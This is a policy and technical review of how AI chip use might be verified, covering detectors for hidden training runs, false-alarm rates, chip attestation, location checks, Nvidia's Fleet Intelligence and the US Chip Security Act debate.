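Researchers have tested one of the rated mechanisms, workload classification, in the laboratory. Its main aim is to tell whether an AI chip is training a model, running a finished one (inference) or doing something unrelated to AI. An inspector could then find an undeclared training run without seeing the operator's code or data.

### The 95 per cent figure

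Papers on AI governance have for several years quoted an accuracy of 95 per cent for classifying AI workloads. The figure comes from tests on data from a research cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with 448 Nvidia V100 chips. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) published measurements from 3,430 AI training jobs run there, covering 26 variants of ten common models. Seven readings from each chip recorded how busy it was, how much memory it used, its temperature and its power draw. The researchers built classifiers from 80 per cent of the data and tested them on the rest, where the best was about 93 per cent accurate. *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) reported accuracy above 95 per cent, achieved by summarising whole recordings instead of using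 a single minute from each.

The classifiers were tested on identifying which model a job was training. Every job was AI training, so the test could not show whether a classifier would mistake inference or a climate simulation for training. The test also did not include any attempts to disguise a job. The way the data was split between building and testing the classifiers may have made the task easier. Many jobs used several chips, so the 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 recordings, and Weiss and colleagues appear to have divided these without keeping each job's recordings together. A classifier could have learned from one chip's recording and then been tested on another chip's recording from the same job.

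The figure's meaning changed as other writers cited it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) described it fairly accurately, as 95 per cent accuracy at "distinguishing AI workloads across ten different model architectures", and warned that the result might not apply to frontier AI. By April 2026, Ansari was presenting it as the accuracy of identifying AI training, which neither MIT paper had tested. Ansari also pointed out that no published study had measured how often power-based detection raises false alarms.

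### Three experiments from 2026

Later that year, three studies tested detection on newer chips and included deliberately disguised training in their tests. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the telemetry Nvidia chips already report. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around a chip's power cable. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of sensor to check whether a chip was doing the work its operator had declared.

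| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Nine Nvidia models, up to eight chips at once | One H200 | One H200 |
| Sensor | The chip's own telemetry, read once a second | External current probe, about 10 million readings a second | External current probe, about 200,000 readings a second |
| Recordings | 1,404 runs: 867 of training (421 disguised), 352 of inference, 185 of other work | 1,610 five-second recordings: 510 of ordinary training, 680 of disguised training, 170 of inference, 250 of other work | 62 runs lasting 23.4 hours: ordinary and disguised training, inference, idling and other work |
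| Split between building and testing | By run | By AI model | By day |
| Ordinary training detected | 98.9% (all training, including familiar disguises) | 94–100% | 100% |
| False alarms | 3.06% | Not separated from the overall accuracy of 97% | 0.6% of inference, 0.1% of idling |
| Lowest detection of an unfamiliar disguise | 43% | 48–88%, or 98–100% with an added rule | 99.9% |

The last row does not rank the methods, because the three studies used different disguises.

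### Reading the chip's own telemetry

Rahman and Tajdari's method relies on the extra computation that training requires. During inference, a chip only runs data forward through the model. During training, it also works backwards to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training therefore needs about three times as much computation as inference for the same amount of text. An operator can spread the extra work out but cannot train the model without it.

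A simple rule based on how the chip balances arithmetic against memory access would not reliably distinguish training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 unusual kinds of inference on an H100, and 101 of them fell within the range typical of training. Their classifier therefore also looks for patterns over time, such as repeated cycles in the power draw. It is a random forest, made up of 400 decision trees that each vote on the answer.

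The classifier used nine types of hardware readings, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use, which Nvidia chips can supply without slowing down. The training runs ranged from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion parameters. The other workloads included physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering.

Rahman and Tajdari divided the runs into five groups and tested the classifier on each group after building it from the other four. It was right 98.2 per cent of the time with 30 seconds of telemetry, and almost as accurate with five. Each run stayed within one group, but other runs of the same workload could be in the data used to build the classifier. That probably made little difference, because accuracy still averaged 97.6 per cent when they held back entire workloads and left out disguised training.

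The researchers then spent five rounds alternating between inventing disguises and improving the classifier. They tried 20 families of disguise. A classifier trained without disguised examples missed one of these families every time. Once it had been trained on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time.

A verifier would also face disguises that nobody had anticipated. Rahman and Tajdari tested for this by leaving each family of disguises out of the data in turn. Detection averaged 92.2 per cent but fell below 90 per cent for five of the 20 families. Training spread across several chips was much harder to hide, and the classifier detected at least 99.6 per cent of it.

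The results were weakest when the evader knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked. The improved classifier then detected between 43 and 87 per cent of the disguises it had not seen. Rahman and Tajdari call this a "disaster scenario", comparable to an AI developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its classifier. Treating it as exceptional seems too optimistic for a treaty, because governments would probably insist on inspecting a detector before accepting its use. An evader who understands the detector should be the normal case, and for that case the 43 to 87 per cent range is a better guide than the headline accuracy of 98.2 per cent.

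### Putting a probe on the power cable

An operator who controls a chip's software could forge its telemetry. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this problem with a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and senses changes in the current. The verifier can own the coil, which doesn't rely on the chip's telemetry.

Researchers recorded 17 open language models with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of non-AI work. In the main test, the classifier had to recognise work by models it had not seen before. The most useful clue was the moment at the end of each training step when the chip updates the model's weights. Memory speed usually limits this update, so the current drops briefly.

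A verifier might not need such a fast sensor. Almost all the useful signal was below 20,000 cycles a second, and accuracy was still about 95 per cent after Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate by a factor of 256.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four disguises. A classifier trained on three of them detected the fourth at least 99 per cent of the time in three of the four cases. In the remaining case, the 95 per cent confidence interval for detection was 48 to 88 per cent. They then added a rule that looks for the weight update directly, which raised detection to between 98 and 100 per cent. But they designed the rule with this disguise in mind, so the higher figure does not show how well the detector would detect an unfamiliar one. The rule also added some false alarms on recordings they had not used to set it.

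The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent on the four models for which the slowdown was measured. That might be unacceptable to a company racing its competitors but tolerable for a government with plenty of chips and no deadline.

Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings cover only the stage in which a model reads a prompt, not the stage in which it writes an answer. Their method also did not work well when Kimpson rebuilt both versions of the classifier from the pair's published data and applied them to new recordings from the same model of chip. The version that had learned from disguised training labelled all ordinary prompt reading as training. The version that had not learned from it made this mistake only 2.4 per cent of the time, but missed one disguised run completely.

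Kimpson's replication was inexact. It used a slower sampling rate and reached about 91 per cent accuracy on the original recordings, compared with the published 97 per cent. Still, a verifier would face similar differences in equipment and software.

### Checking a declaration instead

A classifier for unknown work needs examples of both permitted and forbidden work, and it can fail when an operator disguises forbidden work in a way that doesn't resemble any of the examples. In the stricter alternative, which Scher and Thiergart rated High, the verifier records the work that the operator has declared and later flags anything that does not match.

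A check against declared work is harder to evade in one respect, because hidden training has to look like the particular work declared, not just unlike training. However, an alarm is less informative, because it means only that the chip did something undeclared. In Kimpson's experiment, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time when the chip ran undeclared test programs unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not prove a violation.

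The declaration in this experiment covered three activities of one small language model (168 million parameters): reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. Kimpson fitted the check to recordings of these activities, set the alarm threshold with recordings from another day, and ran the monitor on recordings from a third. The method, an isolation forest, repeatedly divides the data at random and counts how many divisions it takes to separate each five-second window from the rest. Unusual windows need fewer divisions, so they get higher scores. An alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows score above the threshold.

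The check detected at least 99.9 per cent of the windows in every group of disguised training, although it had been given no examples of training. On the test day, it also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference. The episodes lasted five seconds to four minutes, and the median delay before an alarm was three seconds. However, an alarm was already on when 47 of the episodes began, which makes this result slightly less impressive.

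The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, which is encouraging, but the chip was idle for all but 29 minutes of that time. With so little data from inference, the true rate there could plausibly be as high as six false alarms an hour.

It is also too early to conclude that checking declarations works better than classifying unknown work. Kimpson did not test the disguise that most hindered detection in the other two studies, or adapt any disguises to the detector. A classifier trained on recordings of the same chip also caught all 188 episodes.

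The check depends heavily on the reference, the set of recordings of declared work. When Kimpson left an activity out of the reference, the monitor raised an alarm almost every time the chip performed it. These alarms are a nuisance, but they let the verifier see the problem. Other faults in the reference, including deliberate corruption, could make the check fail without the verifier noticing. In one test with a faulty reference, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms.

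The absence of alarms does not show that a monitor works. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the reference recordings and regularly test the monitor with workloads that should trigger an alarm. These workloads need to closely resemble the declared ones, because a monitor that recognises obvious training can still miss something subtler.

Inspectors would also have to make recordings on several days. A reference made from about four minutes of inference on one day wrongly flagged 11 per cent of the rest of that run and 29 per cent of the same work on other days.

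A similar method could check a declaration that a chip is training a model. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* tested a check that had learned only from Llama training runs. It rated training runs of Qwen, a different model family, as similar to those of Llama, and inference as less similar. This experiment also used a single chip.

### Why most alarms could be false

A detector can have an impressive accuracy and still give inspectors mostly false alarms, because forbidden work is likely to be rare. Suppose a verifier monitors 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are forbidden. The detector has 95 per cent sensitivity, meaning that it flags 95 per cent of forbidden jobs. It also has 95 per cent specificity, meaning that it correctly ignores 95 per cent of permitted jobs. On average, the verifier would get

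10 × 0.95 = 9.5 true alarms

9,990 × 0.05 = 499.5 false alarms.

Only 9.5 of the 509 alarms, or 1.9 per cent, would be true, so inspectors would have to investigate about 54 alarms for each forbidden job they found. Overall accuracy does not reflect this problem, because a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.9 per cent accurate in the same example.

The table shows how the result changes with the error rates. Two rows use Rahman and Tajdari's figures, which apply to 30 seconds of telemetry and not to whole jobs, so these rows are only illustrations.

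| Detector | Forbidden jobs flagged | Permitted jobs flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The example above | 95% | 5% | 9.5 | 500 | 1.9% |
| Rahman and Tajdari's main result | 98.9% | 3.06% | 9.9 | 306 | 3.1% |
| The same false alarm rate, with their hardest disguise | 43% | 3.06% | 4.3 | 306 | 1.4% |
| A much lower false alarm rate | 95% | 0.1% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |

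Reducing false alarms helps far more than raising sensitivity from 95 to 99 per cent. A verifier can reduce them by setting a stricter threshold, but the detector then misses more forbidden work. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms than a cloud company that doesn't want to bother its customers.

Continuous monitoring makes false alarms a bigger problem. A day contains 2,880 periods of 30 seconds, so a false alarm rate of 3.06 per cent would produce about 88 false alarms per chip per day. Kimpson's rule of waiting for three flagged windows out of five is one way to filter them. But even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 11,000 an hour in a data centre with 100,000 chips. That rate is based on a single alarm, so it is unreliable, but the calculation shows how low the rate would have to be.

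A second test could also filter the alarms. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would cut the 500 false alarms in the example to about 25 and keep 9 of the true ones. Real tests would probably share some mistakes, because permitted work that resembles training in one power sensor's readings may also resemble it in another's.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much effort it takes to check each one. Inspectors could probably handle 500 if they could settle most of them by recomputing a small sample of the recorded work, but not if they had to take a server apart for every alarm.

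### From one chip to a whole building

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether one meter at a building's power input could detect training, because putting a sensor on every chip would be a large job. In a large training run, many chips compute together and then pause about once a second to exchange results, and their combined power draw falls by roughly 30 per cent during the pause. On a single A100, the same rhythm changes the power draw by only about 0.4 per cent, because the chip has no others to wait for. Large training runs may therefore be easier to detect with such a meter than small ones.

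The rhythm of training is not perfectly steady, since one slow chip can delay all the others. Kimpson and colleagues adapted a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a drifting signal. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and measures the strength of each frequency in every frame. It then finds the strongest path across the frames, penalizing each jump in frequency. Training leaves a strong path that drifts slowly, while inference leaves scattered noise.

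The method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. The meter needs to take only two readings a second, as long as each averages over no more than half a second.

Kimpson and colleagues ran the whole test in simulation, using a mathematical model to generate the power readings because companies keep measurements from whole data centres private. They based the training part on published measurements, but had to design the inference part themselves and have not checked it against real data. The false alarm rate is therefore the less certain of the two results.

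Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight disguises, only one of which seriously weakened the method. In its strongest form, it hid training in 73 per cent of the five-minute periods. A real training run lasts much longer than five minutes, so they also combined the evidence over a full day. This caught 87 per cent of the disguised runs, with a false alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent per run. Nearly all the runs that escaped would also have escaped longer monitoring.

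That disguise also made learning less efficient. In a small real experiment with a 30-million-parameter model, the operator needed 93 per cent more computation to reach the same result. Nobody knows whether the increase would be as large for a leading model.

The method detects training only indirectly, by its rhythm. Some kinds of inference, such as processing a large batch of documents, could have a similar rhythm, and so could the chips' own power management. A verifier could list the known harmless rhythms at each site, but an operator who knew the list could exploit it.

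A power meter is much worse at showing how much computation took place. The total energy *E* that a site uses is roughly

*E* = *r* × *C* + *E*₀

where *C* is the number of operations, *r* is the average energy per operation, and *E*₀ is the energy for everything else, including cooling and idle chips. The verifier can measure only *E*. The energy per operation varies greatly with the type of work, so very different amounts of computation can produce the same electricity reading.

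In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham used measurements on A100s to calculate how much hidden work could not be ruled out with a perfect power meter. In the worst case, this was 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity, or 1,160 chips' worth at a site with 1,000 chips, so the meter alone would provide no useful limit. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 0.41 of capacity, or 410 chips' worth. With the tightest restrictions, including recomputation of the declared work, the limit fell to 0.059, or 59 chips' worth, but this assumes that the declared work took place.

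Measurements from the electricity grid could help find undeclared sites, but they reveal little about what a site is doing. Parshall (2026) estimates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that even 16 H100s would draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American homes use. Such a steady load might attract an inspector's attention, but Koopmanschap and Barten caution that even a 10-megawatt load does not by itself identify an AI facility.

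### Larger clusters, new chips and mixed work

None of the three chip-level experiments involved more than eight chips, while a leading training run uses thousands. Rahman and Tajdari expect large runs to remain recognisable because the chips have to communicate so much. Their results with several chips and the whole-building simulation both support this expectation. A measurement of a real cluster is still missing, ideally one taken with sensors on the chips and a meter on the building at the same time.

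In Rahman and Tajdari's tests on unfamiliar chips, a classifier trained on eight of the nine chip models recognised work on the ninth at least 99.4 per cent of the time. Most of these tests did not involve a new chip generation, however. When they left out the B200, for example, the training data still included two other chips from the same generation, Nvidia's Blackwell. Only a laptop chip had no closely related chip in the data. Classifiers trained on a single consumer chip often scored below 50 per cent on data-centre chips, so the variety of the training data matters. A verifier would be wise to make new recordings for each generation before relying on an old classifier. The studies did not cover chips from AMD, Huawei, Google or Amazon.

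Most of the recordings contain a single workload, repeated without interruption. A commercial data centre might serve thousands of customers with several models, and its activity would change from minute to minute. Rahman and Tajdari did not test inference for many users at once. An operator using Kimpson's method would need to declare and record every kind of work, and nobody has measured how quickly that burden grows.

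An agreement might also permit small training runs. The whole-building method would detect these runs too, but could not reliably show whether one exceeded the limit. That would require an estimate of the amount of computation, which is what power readings provide least well.

### Who controls the sensor

Rahman and Tajdari assume that the chip's owner does not interfere with its telemetry. They say that ensuring this would require a protected way to read the chip's sensors, a signature on every reading, and proof that nobody had altered the monitoring software.

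This matters much less to a cloud company that wants to know what its customers are doing. The company owns the chips and reads the telemetry itself, while a customer usually controls only the software running on its rented machines. The telemetry experiment is therefore fairly close to how a cloud company would use it, but much further from inspections under a treaty, where the owner of the chips is the party being inspected.

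With an external probe, inspectors don't need to trust the chip's readings, but they would have to install a probe on every chip they wanted to monitor and protect it from tampering. The probe must also cover all the relevant cables, and Kimpson's sensor missed the current the chip drew through its slot in the computer. A building-level meter is easier to install and guard, but the operator controls all the equipment behind it and may be able to change the signal before it reaches the meter.

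Verifiers could combine these sensors and look for disagreements between their readings. Rahman and Tajdari tried a simple version on a desktop computer, comparing power readings from a smart plug with the chip's telemetry for 49 workloads. The two readings rose and fell together during ordinary work, but during some of the disguised training, the plug recorded an extra 100 watts or more that did not appear in the chip's telemetry.

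## Licensing, attestation and location checks already in service

A verifier who relies on a chip's telemetry also has to trust the software that reports it. Nvidia's data-centre chips already support attestation, which can prove some facts about that software. Chip makers have sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock, graphics cards that slow down for one kind of work, and software that reports where chips are. These mechanisms are in use on far more hardware than any of the laboratory experiments covered, but mostly by owners who want them to work.

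### Attestation, from the factory to the verifier

Attestation starts with a secret that each chip receives when it is made. On the H100 and later Nvidia data-centre chips, the process is roughly as follows:

1. At the factory, Nvidia stores a unique secret key in the chip's fuses, which nobody can reset, and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts up, it checks that its firmware has Nvidia's signature. It also takes "measurements", which are hashes of the firmware and settings.
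3. A verifier sends the chip a random number.
4. The chip signs the measurements together with the random number, which stops the owner from reusing an old reply, and sends them back.
5. The verifier traces the chip's certificate back to Nvidia, confirms that Nvidia has not cancelled it, and compares the measurements with the expected values.

Nvidia produces a file of expected values with each firmware version. Its online attestation service will do the last step for customers by comparing the chip's measurements with that file and returning a pass or a fail.

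Passing attestation shows that the chip is genuine and is running firmware that Nvidia recognises. It does not show who owns the chip, where it is, or whether it is training a model, so an operator could pass every check during a forbidden training run. Attestation would reveal the chip's work only if the attested firmware recorded it, as in Shavit's proposal for snapshots. The result also depends on trusting Nvidia, which creates the keys and publishes the expected values, and a Chinese inspector might reasonably hesitate to do that.

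The main commercial use is "confidential computing", in which a cloud customer puts its model and data into the chip's trusted execution environment. The customer checks the chip's attestation before sending them in encrypted form, and the cloud company that owns the machine should not be able to read them. This resembles treaty verification more than most commercial uses do, because the party under suspicion owns the hardware.

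However, the protection is mainly against the owner's software, and researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated such protections. Intel and AMD, which make the main processors in these servers, say their products are not designed to resist such attacks, and Nvidia says the same of sophisticated physical attacks. This limit is sensible when the owner is a cloud company, which guards its buildings and would lose customers by attacking them, but it is a serious gap when the owner is a government with its own laboratory.

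### Protecting many chips at once

Confidential computing on Nvidia's H100 at first covered a single chip. Nvidia then added a mode for all eight AI chips in a server. This mode encrypts traffic between the AI chips and the main processor, but not traffic sent directly between AI chips. The next generation, Blackwell, can encrypt that traffic too. In January 2026, Nvidia announced that its Vera Rubin NVL72 system would extend the protection to a rack of 72 AI chips, including the main processors and the links between chips.

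A leading training run is much larger than a rack. A run on 10,000 chips would fill about 139 of these racks, and the verifier would need attestations from all of them. Collecting that many signed replies is not especially difficult, but each attestation describes only the chip that produced it, so it cannot reveal that the operator left another 5,000 chips off the list. To learn the size of a training run, the verifier would still need inspections or network taps.

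### Features that customers pay to unlock

In 2023 Intel began selling server processors with some working features switched off, including circuits that speed up compression and encryption, under a scheme called Intel On Demand. To turn on a feature, a customer bought a licence, a signed file for that particular processor, and loaded it using ordinary server software. The processor checked the file, stored it and turned on the feature at the next restart.

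On Demand shows that a chip maker can sell signed permissions for individual processors, and that the processors can enforce them. The operating licences that Petrie and others have proposed would use many of the same mechanisms.

On Demand is less informative about what would happen when a licence ran out, because a processor without a licence still did all its ordinary work, and a customer who bought a feature outright did not have to renew it. An administrative mistake might slow the customer's work, but it would not stop the data centre.

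Intel On Demand also offered attackers little reward, because breaking it would gain them a feature that Intel was willing to sell them anyway. Breaking an operating licence could make a whole building of smuggled AI chips usable, so even a perfect security record for On Demand would be weak evidence of how well such a licence would resist attack.

### The cryptocurrency mining limiter

Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining had much more motivated opponents. In early 2021 miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers often could not find one. Nvidia announced in February that its new GeForce RTX 3060 would recognise the calculation used to mine the cryptocurrency Ether and perform it at about half speed, while running games normally. Nvidia said that a secure exchange between the chip, its firmware and its driver software would prevent anyone from removing the limit. In May it extended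 the limit to newly made versions of several other cards. By May 2022 miners could mine at full speed on the limited cards.

The limiter both recognised a kind of work and slowed the chip in response, functions that AI proposals usually treat separately. Its task was easier than an AI version's would be, because ether mining was a single, well-known calculation, while AI training takes many forms and developers keep changing it.

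The miners were commercial actors, not a state adversary, and they stood to roughly double what each card could earn. They belong to the weakest group of attackers in Ansari's classification, which existing software protections can in principle handle.

Still, this is one case, and Nvidia wanted to influence who bought its consumer cards. It probably spent less on protecting the limiter than a government would demand for an AI chip. A better-protected limiter might not fail, but this failure is a good reason to be sceptical when a manufacturer says nobody can remove a lock.

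### Locating a chip by signal delay

Attestation can also help to establish where a chip is. In the timing method that Scher and Thiergart rated, a trusted server measures how long the chip takes to return a signed reply. The 300 kilometres per millisecond used earlier is the speed of light in a vacuum, but most long-distance traffic goes through glass fibre, where light covers only about 200. If *t* is the total time in milliseconds and *p* is the time the chip takes to sign, the greatest possible distance in kilometres is

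*d* = 200 × (*t* − *p*) ÷ 2.

A 10-millisecond round trip would put the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server if signing took no time, or within 800 kilometres if signing took 2 milliseconds. A cautious verifier would subtract the signing time only if the owner could not make the chip sign faster. It would also use the higher speed of radio signals if the owner might have a radio link.

An owner can easily delay a reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away. In *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), Brass and Aarne prefer timing to GPS because GPS signals are easier to fake, although GPS is much more precise.

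How precise the check needs to be depends on the place. China's Hainan Island is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip that answers a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds cannot be there. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border. A chip in Hanoi would have to answer a server in the same city within 1.4 milliseconds to show that it was still in Vietnam, and signing the reply might take longer than that. Cables also rarely follow a straight line, so a chip that is still in Vietnam but has a poor connection could appear to be across the border.

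*NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (Voltgrid News, 2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that the location check is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, or about a third of a millisecond of round-trip time over fibre. This is accurate enough to identify most countries but not to tell nearby data centres apart. The check also cannot identify who is using the chip, which matters because a customer in China can rent a chip that stays in Malaysia. The result is reliable only if the chip's signing key stays secret.

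Dorsey (2026) writes in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, also says that working prototypes exist. Both support compulsory location checks. Such a demonstration shows that an H100 can answer a challenge and that a server can time the answer, but it does not measure how accurate the method is across the networks of dozens of countries. CSET's figure of 20 miles is a best case and does not come from a trial against smugglers.

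A CSET study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen also compared signal timing with the alternatives. Feldgoise describes it in Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?* The study covers five categories of check: in-person, postal and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes GPS and signal timing. The researchers asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal timing met all four criteria.

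They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of timing and physical inspections. Inspections did not find more smuggled chips per dollar than timing in any scenario. The result strongly favors timing, but it depends on the simulation's assumptions about how smugglers behave. Feldgoise says timing has "serious limitations" and recommends supplementing it with inspections, especially to follow up suspicious results.

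False alarms should be less of a problem here than in the search for secret training runs, because smuggling is much more common. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is about 2 per cent of the 20.2 million leading AI chips that Epoch AI has counted worldwide. If a check covered a million chips, of which 2 per cent had been smuggled, and it flagged all of those and 1 per cent of the rest, the result would be

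1,000,000 × 0.02 = 20,000 true alarms

980,000 × 0.01 = 9,800 false alarms.

About two-thirds of the alarms would be true, compared with 1.9 per cent in the earlier workload-detection example. Investigators could still struggle to follow up 29,800 alarms. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, has "extremely constrained resources", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

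### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, as an optional service in December 2025. The company stressed that customers would install the software themselves and that its chips had no tracking hardware. It made the service generally available for free in May 2026.

A small program on each server collects telemetry and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. Customers can see how busy their chips are, which ones are overheating and which are likely to fail. The program can't change anything on the server, and its code is public so that customers can check what it collects. It also requests an attestation from each chip every day, or whenever the customer wants one.

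Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, can produce attestations for confidential computing but supplies only telemetry to Fleet Intelligence. Even on the newer chips, the attestation Nvidia describes covers firmware and configuration and does not prove that the other readings are accurate.

The service's location check is less clear. According to Nvidia's technical description from May, customers can view their chips by "compute zone", a group of machines enrolled at the same site. On its own, that would be little more than the customer's word for where the chips are. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence assesses location from telemetry and communication delays. Measuring delays would make the check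 considerably stronger if trusted servers did the timing and the chip signed each reply.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make the software compulsory outside the United States for "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security would be able to use the results in its audits. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that Nvidia would also keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

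The announcement came two weeks after the US Commerce Department issued a rule meant to stop companies getting around export controls by renting chips in other countries. Martin writes that the rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Nvidia was also under political pressure because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was about to testify to Congress about China's access to its products.

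Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 chips, by Nvidia's count. It is the largest deployment of any monitoring system described so far, but that number is less than a quarter of the estimated number of chips smuggled into China in two years. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia did not give a start date, list the chip models covered or explain what would happen to a company that refused.

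The software also would not let Nvidia switch off a smuggled chip, though Nvidia could probably use the data to work out how the chip got there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*.

A smuggler would not install the program, so the most useful signal may be chips that fail to report. If a neocloud buys 5,000 chips and only 4,000 report, somebody has to visit the site to find out whether the other 1,000 are broken, still in boxes or in China. Without those visits, the requirement would mostly produce records of chips that nobody has smuggled.

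### The dispute over the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would direct the US government to require such checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 9 May 2025, and four House members from both parties introduced a companion bill six days later, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). One of the four was Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, wrote that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November.

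Foster's account comes from one side of a political argument, as he is a sponsor of the bill. He said that Nvidia's representatives "never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked for confirmation, as Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) also reports.

There are good reasons to find the idea plausible, though. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location checks are "technically feasible to develop". Less than three weeks after the interview appeared, Nvidia told its overseas customers to use software that it says verifies location. That would be an odd instruction if the company thought such checks were infeasible.

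The two sides may also be talking about different things. Nvidia's engineers could be confident that they can build a location check, while the industry association doubts that every exporter could run one reliably, everywhere, by a legal deadline. Trade associations want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before it becomes compulsory. The Action Fund calls this a catch-22, because nobody can validate it at that scale without first deploying it. The government could avoid this problem by first requiring the checks only on new chips going to a few high-risk countries, publishing the error rates, and then deciding whether to expand the requirement.

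Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* goes further than the industry association and argues that tracking chips in real time is "simply not feasible at scale". It also argues that knowing a chip's location is of little use without knowing who controls the server, since a chip in Singapore might be used by an American company or by an intermediary with ties to China. The second argument is stronger because the bill does not require continuous tracking, and even its strictest option only requires a chip to signal its location when it comes online.

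The bill has also become more flexible since its introduction. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic inspections would count. The mechanism must use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date the bill becomes law.

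That wording addresses much of the industry's objection, because the law would not require an infeasible technique, but it also means the law might achieve very little. The department could settle for occasional inspections, and Rehman points out that "periodic" does not mean random or unannounced. An owner who knew the date of an inspection could return the missing chips for the day. This would be hard with 10,000 chips but easier with a few hundred, which would fit in a couple of lorries.

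Some supporters do not expect a complete solution. "No tool is foolproof", according to a letter published by Senator Tom Cotton's office. For export enforcement, a check is still useful if it catches some smugglers and raises costs for the others.

By December the Chip Security Act's best chance of passing was as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 3 December Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) described growing interest in new restrictions as Huang testified. On 9 December Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) reported that the defence bill for 2027 included language from the Act. That language had not yet become law.

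### Customers who have something to hide

Commercial use is a good way to measure how often a system fails by accident. If Fleet Intelligence checked 100,000 chips every day, it would perform 36.5 million checks a year, and a fault that wrongly failed one check in a million would appear about 37 times. The true number of checks is lower because older chips do not support attestation, but it should still be large enough to estimate the error rate. The designs for operating licences badly need this kind of measurement. Nvidia could provide it by publishing how often honest customers' chips fail the checks.

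It is much harder to learn whether a system resists cheating when its customers have nothing to gain from cheating. Reuters reported in 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google already tracks the location of the AI chips in its own data centres for security purposes. Google has no reason to deceive itself, so its system could work perfectly for years without anyone testing it against a dishonest owner. The same is true of a cloud company that installs Fleet Intelligence to find overheating chips.

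The new requirement for neoclouds is a slightly harder test, since some of them may have chips they would rather not report. Most will probably comply, because they want to keep buying from Nvidia. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that if the software helped to get exports approved, "by all means, we're going to do it". The threat of losing future supplies works well on such a company, but much less well on a smuggler who sells the chips once and disappears, or on a government that already has all the chips it expects to get.

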